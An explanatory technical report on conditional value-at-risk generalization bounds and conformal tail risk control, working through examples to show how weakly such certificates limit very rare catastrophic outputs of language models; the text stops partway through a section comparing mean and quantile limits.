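# Do tail-risk generalization bounds limit rare catastrophic outputs of AI systems?

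## What a tail-risk bound certifies

A tail-risk generalization bound uses a finite number of test results to set an upper limit, at a stated confidence level, on the average severity of the worst fraction of a system's outputs. This average is called conditional value-at-risk. It comes from finance, where analysts use it to judge how much a portfolio could lose in bad times. Machine-learning researchers adopted it because a model can perform well on average and still make a few disastrous mistakes.

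People hope that such a bound could support claims about catastrophic outputs of AI systems. A developer cannot test every request the public will send. An output that gives someone a workable route to a pathogen might occur once in a hundred million uses, so a million tests would most likely miss it. A bound on the worst thousandth of outputs seems relevant because such an output, if it occurs at all, would be among the worst. Whether the bound limits such outputs depends first on exactly what it certifies, and then on several further steps.

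### Why an average can mislead

Suppose an assistant answers requests from the public. A judge, either a person or another model, assigns each output a loss, a number from 0 to 1 that is higher for worse outputs. A correct recipe might receive 0, a rude reply 0.1, and working instructions for a bomb 1. Z denotes the loss on one random use. It is random because requests differ and because a language model samples its words, so the same request can produce different answers.

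The usual summary of the loss is its mean, E[Z]. Suppose one assistant has a loss of 0.001 on every answer, while another has a loss of 0 on 999 answers in 1,000 and 1 on the other. Both have a mean loss of 0.001. The mean can even improve while the tail gets worse. If every output has a loss of 0.01, and an update halves that loss but causes a loss of 1 once in 1,000 uses, the mean drops from 0.01 to about 0.006. Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, make the same point with self-driving cars and medicine. An error of a few centimeters when passing another vehicle, or a slightly excessive dose of a dangerous compound, can be disastrous, and training for a better average may not remove such mistakes.

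### The quantile and the tail average

An analyst who cares about the tail first picks its size, the tail fraction α. The quantile, which finance calls value-at-risk (VaR), marks where the tail begins. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define it as the lowest threshold that the loss stays at or below with probability at least 1 − α:

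$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)=\inf\{t : P(Z\le t)\ge 1-\alpha\}$$

VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond that threshold. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) point out in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* that the largest loss can grow a great deal without changing VaR. Their example is a trader with an uncovered option position, who has a very small chance of an enormous loss that VaR may not reflect.

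Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst α share of outcomes. At α = 1 it equals the mean, and as α shrinks toward 0 it rises toward the largest possible loss. At α = 0.001, the two assistants above, which have the same mean loss, have CVaRs of 0.001 and 1.

A small case shows the calculation. Ten equally likely outputs have these losses:

0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9

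Their mean is 0.24. With α = 0.2 the tail holds exactly two outputs, and CVaR is (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75. With α = 0.25 the tail holds two and a half outputs, so the calculation takes the two worst and half of the third:

(0.9 + 0.6 + ½ × 0.3)/2.5 = 1.65/2.5 = 0.66

VaR at α = 0.25 is 0.3. The average of all losses at or above 0.3 is 0.6, the average of those strictly above it is 0.75, and CVaR lies between the two. This is why Sarykalin and colleagues warn against reading CVaR as the average of losses beyond VaR. That reading is right when losses vary continuously but can go wrong when many outcomes share the same loss, as they normally do when a judge gives most outputs a 0. If the worst loss increases from 0.9 to 1, VaR remains 0.3 and CVaR rises to 0.70.

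### Two formulas for CVaR

Two other ways of writing CVaR make the theory possible. The first turns it into a minimization:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\inf_{\mu}\left\{\mu+\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(Z-\mu)_+\right]}{\alpha}\right\}$$

Here μ is a trial threshold, and (Z − μ)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds μ, or 0 if it does not. In the ten-loss case with α = 0.25, only the losses 0.6 and 0.9 exceed a threshold of 0.3, by 0.3 and 0.6, so the average excess over all ten outputs is 0.09. The formula gives 0.3 + 0.09/0.25 = 0.66, as before. A threshold of 0.2 gives 0.68, and one of 0.6 gives 0.72. The minimum falls at the quantile because raising μ by a small step adds that step to the first term and subtracts P(Z > μ)/α times the step from the second. This lowers the total only while P(Z > μ) exceeds α.

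Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved the formula for continuous losses, but it also holds for losses that aren't continuous. (Their level, like that of Sarykalin and colleagues, is one minus the tail fraction, so a level of 0.99 means a tail fraction of 0.01.) An analyst can use the formula to compute an empirical CVaR directly, with the test losses in place of the true distribution. Since CVaR is the minimum of the expression over μ, any μ gives a valid upper limit on CVaR. For example, setting μ = 0 shows that CVaR is at most E[Z]/α when losses are never negative.

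The second formula describes CVaR as a worst case over altered probabilities. Let P be the original distribution of outcomes, and let Q be any distribution that multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most 1/α. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\sup_{Q\,:\,dQ/dP\,\le\,1/\alpha}\mathbb{E}_Q[Z]$$

In the ten-loss case, each output has probability 0.1, and with α = 0.25, Q can multiply that by up to 4. The worst Q puts 0.4 on the loss of 0.9, 0.4 on the loss of 0.6 and 0.2 on the loss of 0.3, so the mean under Q is 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.66. Rockafellar and colleagues, in *Generalized Deviations in Risk Analysis*, call the permitted set of reweightings the risk envelope. Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, use the same idea to protect groups that are scarce in the data, by letting their weight grow up to the cap. CVaR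 therefore also gives some protection against a change between testing and use, within that cap.

### From test results to a bound

Everything so far concerns the true distribution of losses, which nobody knows. A developer has n test losses and can compute their empirical CVaR, written Ĉ below. A generalization bound guarantees that the true CVaR is at most Ĉ plus an error term, except with a small probability over the draw of the test data.

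Many such bounds are called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" refers to the error term and "probably" to the small chance that the inequality fails. PAC-Bayesian bounds apply even when a developer chooses among many models after seeing the data. If the developer tries a thousand models on the same tests and keeps the best one, that model may have scored well by luck, and the bound has to allow for this. The developer therefore fixes a prior ρ₀, a set of weights over the candidate models, before testing and reports a posterior ρ̂, the weights after testing. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ̂‖ρ₀) measures how far the weights have moved. It is the average, under the posterior, of the logarithm of the ratio of new weight to old.

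The theorem of Mhammedi and colleagues reads as follows in its published form. Let ℓ(h, X) be the loss of model h on test case X, with values from 0 to 1, and let the n test cases be independent draws from one distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\hat\rho}\left[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell(h,X))\right]\;\le\;\hat C+\sqrt{\frac{27\,\hat C K}{5\alpha n}}+2\varepsilon\hat C+\frac{27K}{5\alpha n}$$

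where

$$K=\mathrm{KL}(\hat\rho\,\|\,\rho_0)+\ln\frac{N}{\delta},\qquad N=\left\lceil\log_2\frac{n}{\alpha}\right\rceil,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N/\delta)}{\alpha n}}+\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{3\alpha n}$$

The left side is the true CVaR, averaged over models if the posterior puts weight on more than one. On the right, Ĉ is the empirical CVaR of the test losses, with each test's loss first averaged over models in the same way. The next two terms have Ĉ as a factor, so they are zero when every test loss is zero. The additive term 27K/(5αn) remains even then, because the number of tests, n, is finite.

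The complexity term K combines a penalty for choosing among models with a penalty for the confidence level. The proof contains a tuning parameter whose best value depends on the data, so Mhammedi and colleagues cover a grid of N possible values at once. N enters the bound only through its logarithm.

The bound divides by αn, the expected number of tests in the tail, instead of by n, because so little of the data bears on the worst α share. The proof takes the worst reweighting Q from the second formula and multiplies each loss by the weight Q gives it. The resulting variable has an ordinary mean equal to CVaR and can be as large as 1/α. Estimating the mean of a variable that is usually small but occasionally very large takes many samples.

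The case Ĉ = 0 also shows where the additive term comes from. The inequality in the main branch of the proof then reduces to C ≤ √(27CK/(5αn)), where C is the true CVaR. Squaring both sides and dividing by C gives C ≤ 27K/(5αn). An older technique would give an error of order √((KL + ln(n/δ))/(αn)) even when every test loss is 0, and that error shrinks much more slowly as n grows.

The preprint by Mhammedi and colleagues has ln(N/δ)/(2αn) under the root in ε, but the published version has 2 ln(N/δ)/(αn), which makes the root twice as large. The published constant is the one that follows from the proof, which applies a standard inequality to weights with variance at most 1/α. Atbir and colleagues restate the theorem in 2026 with the preprint's root. All three versions have the same 27/5 in the additive term, the only term that matters when the tests show zero loss.

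The bound depends mainly on two conditions. The loss must stay between 0 and 1, and the tests must be independent draws from the same distribution for which the theorem limits CVaR. A thousand paraphrases of one request are not a thousand independent tests. Mulumudi and colleagues relax both conditions by proving bounds for losses with no maximum, under an assumption about their moments, and for data whose dependence fades quickly over time.

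### A million tests without a loss

Suppose a developer freezes one model and runs it on n = 1,000,000 independent requests. Each test case pairs a request with one sampled answer, so it includes the randomness in the model's wording. The judge gives every output a loss of 0. The developer sets α = 0.001 and δ = 0.025.

With only one candidate model, fixed before testing, prior and posterior both put all their weight on it, and the KL term is 0. The grid size follows from n/α = 1,000,000,000, whose base-2 logarithm is about 29.9, so N = 30. Then

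K = ln(30/0.025) = ln 1,200 ≈ 7.09

27K/(5αn) = (27 × 7.09)/(5 × 1,000) ≈ 0.038

The theorem certifies, with 95% confidence, that CVaR at α = 0.001 is at most 0.038. This upper limit is the certified level, c. In other words, the worst thousandth of the model's outputs, under the conditions of the test, has an average loss of at most 0.038. Since Ĉ is 0, all of the 0.038 comes from the uncertainty that remains under this theorem after a million tests without a fault.

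Choosing the model after testing would raise the certified level. If the developer had started with 1,000 versions, given them equal prior weight and kept one based on the tests, the KL term would be ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The certified level would then be about 0.076, even if the chosen version had the same clean record.

A developer with a single fixed model can get a tighter bound than 0.038. Mhammedi and colleagues also prove an inequality for one fixed loss variable, without the KL term or the grid, and on the same million zeros it gives about 0.012, about a third as large. But a tail of one in a thousand is 100,000 times more probable than an event of one in a hundred million, so the choice of inequality is not the main difficulty.

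### Three probabilities

The example involves three small probabilities, and it is easy to take one for another.

| Symbol | What it is the probability or share of | In the example | How it gets its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Worst outcomes over which CVaR averages the loss | 0.001 | The analyst chooses it |
| δ | Test samples so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails | 0.025, used twice for a total of 0.05 | The analyst chooses it |
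| p | Uses of the system that produce a catastrophic output | Unknown | The system and the conditions of use determine it |

The 95% confidence applies to the testing procedure. If many developers ran such campaigns, each with a fresh sample, at most 5% of them would get a false certificate. This does not mean that 95% of outputs are safe or that a catastrophe has a 5% probability. A developer who wanted 99.9% confidence could set δ = 0.0005, which would raise the certified level from 0.038 to about 0.059, but the certificate would still concern the worst thousandth, not a smaller tail.

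α sets only the size of the group over which the bound averages, but it is more easily confused with p. "We tested the one-in-a-thousand tail" sounds like a statement about events that happen at most once in a thousand uses. At α = 0.001, an event with p = 0.00000001 makes up one hundred-thousandth of the group, and its loss is averaged with the rest. Over M = 1,000,000,000 uses, the same event would happen about ten times.

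The certified level of 0.038 is an average loss on the judge's scale, not a probability. A tail in which every output has a loss of 0.038 satisfies the certificate, and so does a tail in which nearly all outputs have a loss of 0 and a few have a loss of 1.

### From the certificate to a claim about catastrophe

What the developer would like to be able to say is that the system will almost certainly produce no catastrophic output over its next billion uses. The certificate concerns an average loss in the worst thousandth of outputs under test conditions. To get from the one to the other, the developer has to do the following:

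1. Turn a limit on the tail average into a limit on p, for an event that may be much rarer than α, and then carry that limit from one use to M uses.
2. Run enough tests for the limit on p to be useful at the scale of M.
3. Show that a loss with a maximum of 1 represents the harm adequately, given that every outcome at the maximum gets the same score whether it injures one person or a million.
4. Show that the judge gives a catastrophic output a high loss. This loss is the severity, s, and each of the million zeros in the example is only as good as the judge who assigned it.
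5. Show that the requests and conditions in deployment match those of the tests, including requests from people who are trying to cause harm.

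## What has been certified for language models

Conformal tail risk control is the most direct application of tail-risk guarantees to language models. It limits the average toxicity of a model's worst answers. In its experiments, a classifier scores the toxicity, and the guarantees cover the worst half, quarter and tenth of outcomes, whereas this report's running example concerns the worst thousandth. The method builds on earlier work on tail limits for ordinary classifiers.

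### Earlier work: certifying a tail and training against one

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) gives a general method for bounding tail measures. The method uses n test losses to construct a curve that lies below the cumulative distribution function with probability at least 1 − δ. For every loss x, this function gives the probability that the loss is at most x. A lower curve puts more probability on high losses, so every quantile read from it is at least as large as the true one. CVaR is an average of the quantiles above 1 − α, so the same average taken from the curve is an upper bound on CVaR. The same curve also bounds the mean and VaR, so an auditor can choose a different measure after testing.

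How tight the limit is depends heavily on the curve. On a task of labeling objects in photographs, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the best method certified a CVaR limit of 0.419, while the value on test data was 0.207. A curve based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is weak in the tails, gave a limit of 0.971, while the test value was 0.228. The only language task in these experiments was recognizing emotions in Reddit comments, so no model generated text.

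Zollo and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to language models in *Prompt Risk Control*. Their method compares candidate prompts, the instructions that precede a user's request, by upper bounds on measures such as CVaR, whereas developers would normally keep the prompt with the best average score. They tested the method on chat, medical question summaries and code.

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2024) finetunes the model itself with reinforcement learning to reduce the CVaR of negative or toxic text. Such training may well make the tail lighter, but it gives no upper bound on the remaining risk. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson et al., 2025) makes this point about risk-sensitive training in general. The developer still needs to run fresh tests on the finetuned model and compute a bound from them.

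Some guarantees for language models mention risk but do not limit a tail. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) bounds a mean loss, such as the rate of safety violations. *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (2025) uses CVaR in a rule for filtering answers, which requires the worst dropped answers to be more severe, on average, than the worst kept answers by at least a set margin. The rule does not limit how severe the worst answers that users see can be.

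### How conformal tail risk control works

Conformal methods leave a trained model as it is. They use a set of labeled cases, the calibration set, to choose a setting that governs how the model's outputs are used. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, choose the threshold of a filter in this way. The filter relies on a cheap scoring model, because nobody can have people rate every answer before a user sees it. The procedure has five steps:

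1. For each of n calibration prompts, sample a set of candidate answers from the language model.
2. Give every candidate a machine score from the cheap model and a human score from raters. The human score counts as the truth.
3. For a threshold λ, keep the candidates with a machine score below λ. The prompt's loss at λ is the highest human score among them, or 0 if none is left and the system declines to answer.
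4. At each λ, compute the empirical CVaR of the n losses and an upper confidence limit on the true CVaR.
5. Choose the loosest λ at which the limit is no higher than the target c, provided that the same holds at every stricter λ.

Suppose a prompt has four candidates with machine scores of 0.05, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and human scores of 0.1, 0.02, 0.6 and 0.3. A threshold of 0.3 keeps the first two, and the loss is 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the first three, and the loss rises to 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 keeps all four, and the loss stays at 0.6 because the fourth candidate's human score is only 0.3.

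The loss at a given λ is the worst human score among the kept candidates, so the system can return any of them without exceeding it. The loss never falls as λ rises, so neither does the true CVaR, which crosses the target at a single point. The procedure can pick too loose a threshold only if the confidence limit at that point comes out too low, which has a probability of about δ. It therefore needs no penalty for trying many thresholds, unlike the choice among a thousand models in the running example. The argument makes no assumption about how well the machine scores agree with the human ones, so a poor scorer makes the filter stricter but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

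In the main variant, the upper limit in step 4 comes from a normal approximation:

$$U(\lambda)=\hat C(\lambda)+z_{1-\delta}\,\frac{\hat\sigma(\lambda)}{\sqrt n},\qquad \hat\sigma(\lambda)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{sd}\left(\max\{L_i(\lambda),\hat q(\lambda)\}\right)$$

Here Ĉ(λ) is the empirical CVaR, Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on prompt i, q̂(λ) is the empirical quantile at 1 − α, and z is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. (Chen and colleagues write β for 1 − α and α for the target.) As a rough illustration, if n = 6,000, α = 0.1, and 5% of the prompts have a loss of 0.6 while the rest have a loss of 0, the empirical CVaR is 0.3. The standard deviation of the losses is about 0.131, and dividing by α gives a σ̂ of about 1.31. The upper limit is then 0.3 + 1.645 × 1.31/77.5, or about 0.328, so this threshold would pass with a target of 0.35 but not 0.3.

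Once λ is fixed, the method that takes the least compute is to sample answers until one has a machine score below λ, and return it. The guarantee covers this method only if the system draws candidates as it did in calibration and declines to answer when they all fail. A system that keeps sampling until an answer passes will eventually answer prompts that counted as refusals, with a loss of 0, during calibration.

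### The toxicity experiment

Chen and colleagues drew 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web that can lead a language model to produce toxic text. For each prompt, they sampled 40 responses from LLaMA 2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. They dropped low-quality responses and near-duplicates, and kept at most 32 per prompt. They used 6,000 randomly chosen prompts to set the threshold and the other 4,000 to test it.

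Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier, scored the responses in place of human raters, who might otherwise have had to rate as many as 192,000 texts (up to 32 responses for each of 6,000 prompts). Whether such a classifier measures toxicity accurately is a separate question. For the machine scorer, Chen and colleagues retrained Detoxify on a biased sample containing only the most and least toxic comments. They made three such scorers, whose rankings of the responses had correlations of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78 with those of the original Detoxify.

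The experiment used tail fractions of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, a confidence level of 95%, and targets from 0.15 to 0.35 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues chose the range of targets by removing the worst outcomes from the data and computing the CVaR of the rest. The CVaR was about 0.36 without the worst 10% of outcomes and about 0.14 without the worst 20%. The targets are therefore based on what a filter can achieve on these prompts, not on how much toxicity is acceptable.

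On the held-out prompts, the main variant and two more conservative ones all kept CVaR within the targets. The main variant's CVaR was closest to the targets, and it needed the fewest samples per answer. Its advantage grew as the tail became smaller. Using a scorer that agreed better with the "human" one also reduced the number of samples.

These results show that the filter works on average, but they are a weak check of the 95% confidence level. Chen and colleagues repeated the main experiment 15 times. A procedure that failed in 10% of independent repeats, twice the permitted rate, would still have no failures in 15 repeats about a fifth of the time.

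### What holds at a finite sample size

Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that the method gives finite-sample guarantees. Their theorem for the main variant is weaker, because it guarantees a probability of at least 1 − δ of meeting the target only in the limit as n grows without bound. It therefore gives no definite guarantee at n = 6,000. With 600 prompts in the worst tenth, many of them toxic, the normal approximation is probably good, but it fails when the tests contain no bad outcomes. On the million zeros of the running example, the standard deviation in the formula is 0, so the upper limit on CVaR is also 0, as though the tests had proved that no output could have a positive loss. The theorem formally excludes this case because it assumes that losses vary continuously, but a developer worried about very rare outputs will usually have this kind of data.

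The two conservative variants hold at any sample size. Both follow the recipe of Snell and colleagues and differ in the curve. One uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, under which the true and empirical distribution functions differ nowhere by more than

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

except with probability δ. For n = 6,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.0175. The method must then allow for the possibility that 1.75% of outcomes have the maximum loss of 1. Those outcomes make up 17.5% of the worst tenth, so the certified level cannot be lower than 0.175, even if every calibration loss is 0. That is already above the lowest target in the experiment. In the running example, ε is 0.00136, which is larger than the whole tail of 0.001, and the certified level is 1, the same as with no tests at all. The other variant uses the Berk–Jones statistic, which takes into account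 that the largest losses in a sample pin down the extreme quantiles more precisely than the DKW inequality assumes. It is tighter, though still more cautious than the normal approximation.

In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested the main variant in 1,000 trials with a much smaller calibration set (n = 200). They used two image tasks and the labeling of emotions in Reddit comments, with α = 0.2, a CVaR target of 0.4 and a required success rate of 90%. CVaR stayed within the target in only about 84% of the trials on each task.

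Most of the gap between 90% and 84% comes from how Shi and colleagues scored the trials. They measured success by the CVaR of 500 test cases, which varies from sample to sample, while Chen and colleagues' method limits the CVaR of the whole population. By the normal approximation, a limit that held for the population exactly 90% of the time would pass this test only about 86% of the time. That leaves about two points attributable to the small sample.

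Their own method is designed for that kind of test. The n ordered calibration losses divide the loss scale into n + 1 intervals. If the calibration cases and the next m cases are independent draws from one distribution without ties, every way of distributing the m new losses over the intervals is equally likely. The method assigns each new loss the highest value in its interval, calculates the CVaR of each allocation, and chooses a level that at least a fraction 1 − δ of these CVaRs do not exceed. The result holds for any n, and a version of it covers tied losses. In the same trials, the method succeeded 92.5% to 95.9% of the time. The older finite-sample methods succeeded every time, but they left CVaR more than 0.3 below the target of 0.4, so they filtered far more than necessary.

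### Conformal risk training

Yeh and colleagues extend a different guarantee to CVaR. Their starting point is conformal risk control, which limits the mean loss on the next case. It chooses the loosest setting λ that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(B+\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)\right)\le c$$

where B is the largest possible loss and stands in for the next case, which nobody has seen yet. The guarantee requires exchangeable cases, meaning that their order carries no information. The next case is then as likely to be any one of the n + 1 as any other.

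The extension uses the first formula for CVaR from the previous section. Yeh and colleagues fix μ, replace every loss L, including B, with μ + (L − μ)₊/α, and apply the same inequality. A limit on the mean of the new losses also limits the CVaR of the original ones. The developer must choose μ using separate data, such as the training set, and the choice affects how tight the limit is. The unseen case counts for more when the tail is smaller. With μ = 0 and B = 1, it enters the sum as 10 at α = 0.1 and as 1,000 at α = 0.001.

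The result has no δ, and Yeh and colleagues describe it as certain, whereas earlier limits held with high probability. But its CVaR is taken over the draw of both the calibration set and the next case. An unlucky calibration set can still lead to a setting whose own CVaR is above the target, and the guarantee does not give the probability of this. Under the guarantee of Chen and colleagues, that probability is about δ.

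A filter added after training can make a model much less useful, because the model has not learned to work with it. Conformal risk training addresses this by making the choice of λ part of training. It splits each training batch in two, using one half to set λ and the other to measure performance at that λ. Each update to the model takes into account how changing the model would change λ. After training, the developer sets λ again on fresh data to keep the guarantee valid.

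Yeh and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, neither of which involves a language model. The first was marking tumors in medical images, with a limit on the mean share of tumor pixels missed rather than on CVaR. At the same limit, the new training reduced false alarms by 23% to 42% on average. The second was operating a large battery that buys and sells electricity, with a limit on the CVaR of trading losses at tail fractions of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. CVaR stayed within the limit, and profit was 7.2% to 22.6% higher than when the limit was applied only after training.

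The battery task also needed a value for B. Yeh and colleagues set it at 100 for a plan carried out in full, because no loss in their training and validation data had been larger. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that larger losses will not occur, which only those data support.

The guarantees require the losses to be exchangeable and monotone. A loss is monotone if, on any given case, it moves in only one direction as λ increases. Language models can violate this condition. If a filter returns the longest answer that passes, loosening the threshold can lower the loss by replacing a toxic answer with a longer, harmless one, while another loosening may raise it. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by using the loss of the worst answer that passes. Yeh and colleagues mention language-model alignment only as an area where they expect their method to be useful.

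### Rare catastrophes and common toxicity

In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) have since adapted the approach to prompts that change over time. The table compares both language-model studies with the other studies and the running example.

| Study | Tail fraction α | Data that set the limit | Loss | Judge | Guarantee |
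|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues, photographs | 0.1 | Labeled photographs | Labeling errors | Dataset labels | 95% confidence at any n |
| Chen and colleagues, main variant | 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 | n = 6,000 prompts | Toxicity of the worst kept answer | Detoxify | 95% confidence as n grows without bound |
| Chen and colleagues, conservative variants | 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 | n = 6,000 prompts | Toxicity of the worst kept answer | Detoxify | 95% confidence at any n |
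| Yeh and colleagues, battery | 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 | Past electricity prices | Trading loss | Market prices | Any n, with the calibration draw as part of the risk |
| Shi and colleagues | 0.2 | n = 200 images or comments | Share of true labels or pixels missed | Dataset labels | 90% confidence at any n, for the next 500 cases |
| Chen and colleagues, changing prompts | 0.25 to 0.1 | A stream of prompts | Toxicity of the worst accepted answer | Detoxify | CVaR of the whole stream approaches the target or less |
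| Running example | 0.001 | n = 1,000,000 tests | Any harm, from 0 to 1 | A person or model | 95% confidence at any n |

Both language-model papers cite rare disasters as their reason for using CVaR. The 2025 paper opens by stating that "undesirable and even catastrophic outputs", including malicious use, are improbable but that a single one could harm society. The 2026 paper describes toxicity as a setting where "rare but catastrophic failures dominate system risk".

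The experiments concern toxic outputs, which are much more common than catastrophic ones. In the 2025 data, CVaR was still about 0.58 after Chen and colleagues removed the worst 5% of outcomes, so high toxicity scores were plentiful. The calibration set contained hundreds of examples of what the filter had to limit, so 6,000 prompts were enough to set a threshold. A set of this size would most likely contain no rare catastrophes.

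The 2025 experiment supports the narrower claim that, on prompts like those in RealToxicityPrompts, the filter keeps the average Detoxify toxicity score of the worst tenth of outcomes below a chosen target. Even the strictest target, 0.15, would allow a loss of 1 on 1.5% of prompts, or 15 million outputs in the running example's billion uses.

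## Events rarer than the tail fraction

When a system starts to produce catastrophic outputs that are much rarer than the tail fraction α, its CVaR can barely change. But each catastrophe still adds to the average, so a certificate limits the catastrophe probability p to at most αc/s, where c is the certified level and s is the loss that a catastrophic output receives. In the running example, this limit allows about 38,000 catastrophes in a billion uses.

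### How averaging dilutes a rare event

Suppose that every catastrophic output has a loss of s, that no other output has a higher loss, and that p is below α. All the catastrophic outputs then belong to the worst α share of outcomes, and they make up a fraction p/α of it. If m is the average loss in the rest of the tail,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{p}{\alpha}\,s+\left(1-\frac{p}{\alpha}\right)m$$

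With p = 10⁻⁶ and α = 0.1, catastrophes make up one hundred-thousandth of the tail. At the maximum loss of 1, they add at most 0.00001 to CVaR. If m is 0.3, CVaR is 0.300007. Over a billion uses, the system would still produce about 1,000 catastrophes.

A test of ordinary size cannot detect such a small change. In the earlier toxicity-filter example, with 6,000 prompts and α = 0.1, the standard error of CVaR was about 0.017, or 1,700 times the most these catastrophes could add to CVaR.

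Dilution can also make the more dangerous of two systems look better. Suppose one assistant never produces a catastrophe and has a CVaR of 0.3001. Another produces one catastrophe in a million uses and has the CVaR just calculated, 0.300007. A developer who chooses the lower CVaR will pick the second, because its ordinary bad outputs are slightly milder.

*Adjusted Expected Shortfall* (Burzoni, Munari and Wang, 2020) describes the general problem in finance, where CVaR is also called expected shortfall. CVaR cannot distinguish between tails that have the same mean. The paper compares two normally distributed losses, one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.125, the other with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. At α = 0.01, both have a CVaR of about 1.33. But the second loss exceeds 2 with a probability of about 3 in 100,000, and the first with a probability below one in a quadrillion.

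Burzoni and colleagues propose setting separate CVaR limits for several tail fractions. At α = 0.0025, the two losses have CVaRs of about 1.39 and 1.55, so a second limit between those values would allow the first loss and exclude the second. A regulator could, for example, set limits for the worst hundredth, thousandth and hundred-thousandth of outcomes, but a developer would need enough test data for the smallest tail.

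### What a certificate implies about p

The reweighting formula for CVaR gives the exact limit on p. It expresses CVaR as the highest mean loss under any distribution Q that multiplies the original probabilities by at most 1/α. Let A be the event that an output is catastrophic, meaning here that its loss is at least s. Assume losses are never negative and the certified level c is below s.

1. If p were greater than α, Q could put all its weight on A. This would multiply the probabilities in A by 1/p, which is within the cap. The mean loss under Q would then be at least s, so CVaR would be above c, contrary to the certificate. Hence p is at most α.
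2. Now let Q multiply the probability of A by 1/α, which makes it p/α, and scale down all other probabilities so that the total is 1. The cap permits this too.
3. Losses outside A are at least 0, so the mean loss under Q is at least sp/α. CVaR is at least as large as this mean, and the certificate limits CVaR to c.

Therefore sp/α ≤ c, or

$$p\;\le\;\frac{\alpha c}{s}$$

The certificate alone cannot give a tighter limit on the rate of catastrophes. A system could have a loss of s with probability αc/s and 0 otherwise. Since c is below s, this probability is below α, and the dilution formula with m = 0 gives a CVaR of exactly c. The system therefore satisfies the certificate while producing catastrophes at the highest rate the inequality allows. Safety researchers worry most about this kind of system, which is harmless in nearly every use but disastrous in a few.

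The certificate limits p only if c is below s. Otherwise, a system with a loss of s on every output would satisfy it.

A developer who knows that the rest of the tail has an average loss of m can use the dilution formula to get a tighter limit, p ≤ α(c − m)/(s − m). With α = 0.1, c = 0.35, s = 1 and m = 0.3, the limit falls from 3.5% to about 0.7%. But this requires separate evidence that the other outputs in the tail have an average loss of at least 0.3, because a certificate provides only an upper limit on losses.

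The proof also works if s is the average loss of the catastrophic outputs instead of their minimum. If a judge gives half of them a loss of 1 and the other half a loss of 0, then s = 0.5, and the limit on p is twice what it would be with s = 1. Engineers use a related quantity called the buffered failure probability, which is the share of worst outcomes whose average loss equals a chosen threshold. *Buffered environmental contours* (2019) describes it as more conservative than the ordinary probability of crossing that threshold. *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (2018) traces the idea to Rockafellar and Royset, who proposed using the inverse of CVaR. With a threshold of s, the limit αc/s also applies to the buffered probability.

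### Event rates under existing certificates

The inequality turns any tail certificate into a maximum event rate. The table gives these rates for the toxicity targets of Chen and colleagues and for the running example, with s = 1.

| Certificate | α | c | Largest possible share of cases with a loss of 1 | Cases in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 7.5% to 17.5% | 75 to 175 million |
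| Chen and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 3.75% to 8.75% | 37.5 to 87.5 million |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 1.5% to 3.5% | 15 to 35 million |
| Running example | 0.001 | 0.038 | 0.0038% | 38,000 |

These are upper limits, not estimates of how often such outputs occur. In the toxicity experiment, the system may also return a milder answer than the one that determines the loss.

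In the running example, p is at most 0.001 × 0.0383, or about 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is one catastrophe in 26,000 uses. The tighter inequality for a single fixed model, with c = 0.012, still allows about 12,000 catastrophes in a billion uses. At a rate of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, a million tests would contain 38 catastrophes on average. The tests contained none, so p is probably lower than the certificate's limit.

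A certificate would need αc = 10⁻⁹ to limit the expected number of catastrophes to one per billion uses. With α = 0.001, the certified level c would have to be 0.000001, about 38,000 times lower than in the example.

### Limits on the mean and on the quantile

A limit on the mean loss E[Z] also limits the probability p of an event with a loss of at least s. Losses are never negative, so the event contributes at least ps to the mean. Hence p ≤ E[Z]/s, which is Markov's inequality.

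For the true distribution, the CVaR limit αCVaR/s is at least as good as the limit from the mean, E[Z]/s, because CVaR is at most E[Z]/α by the minimization formula.

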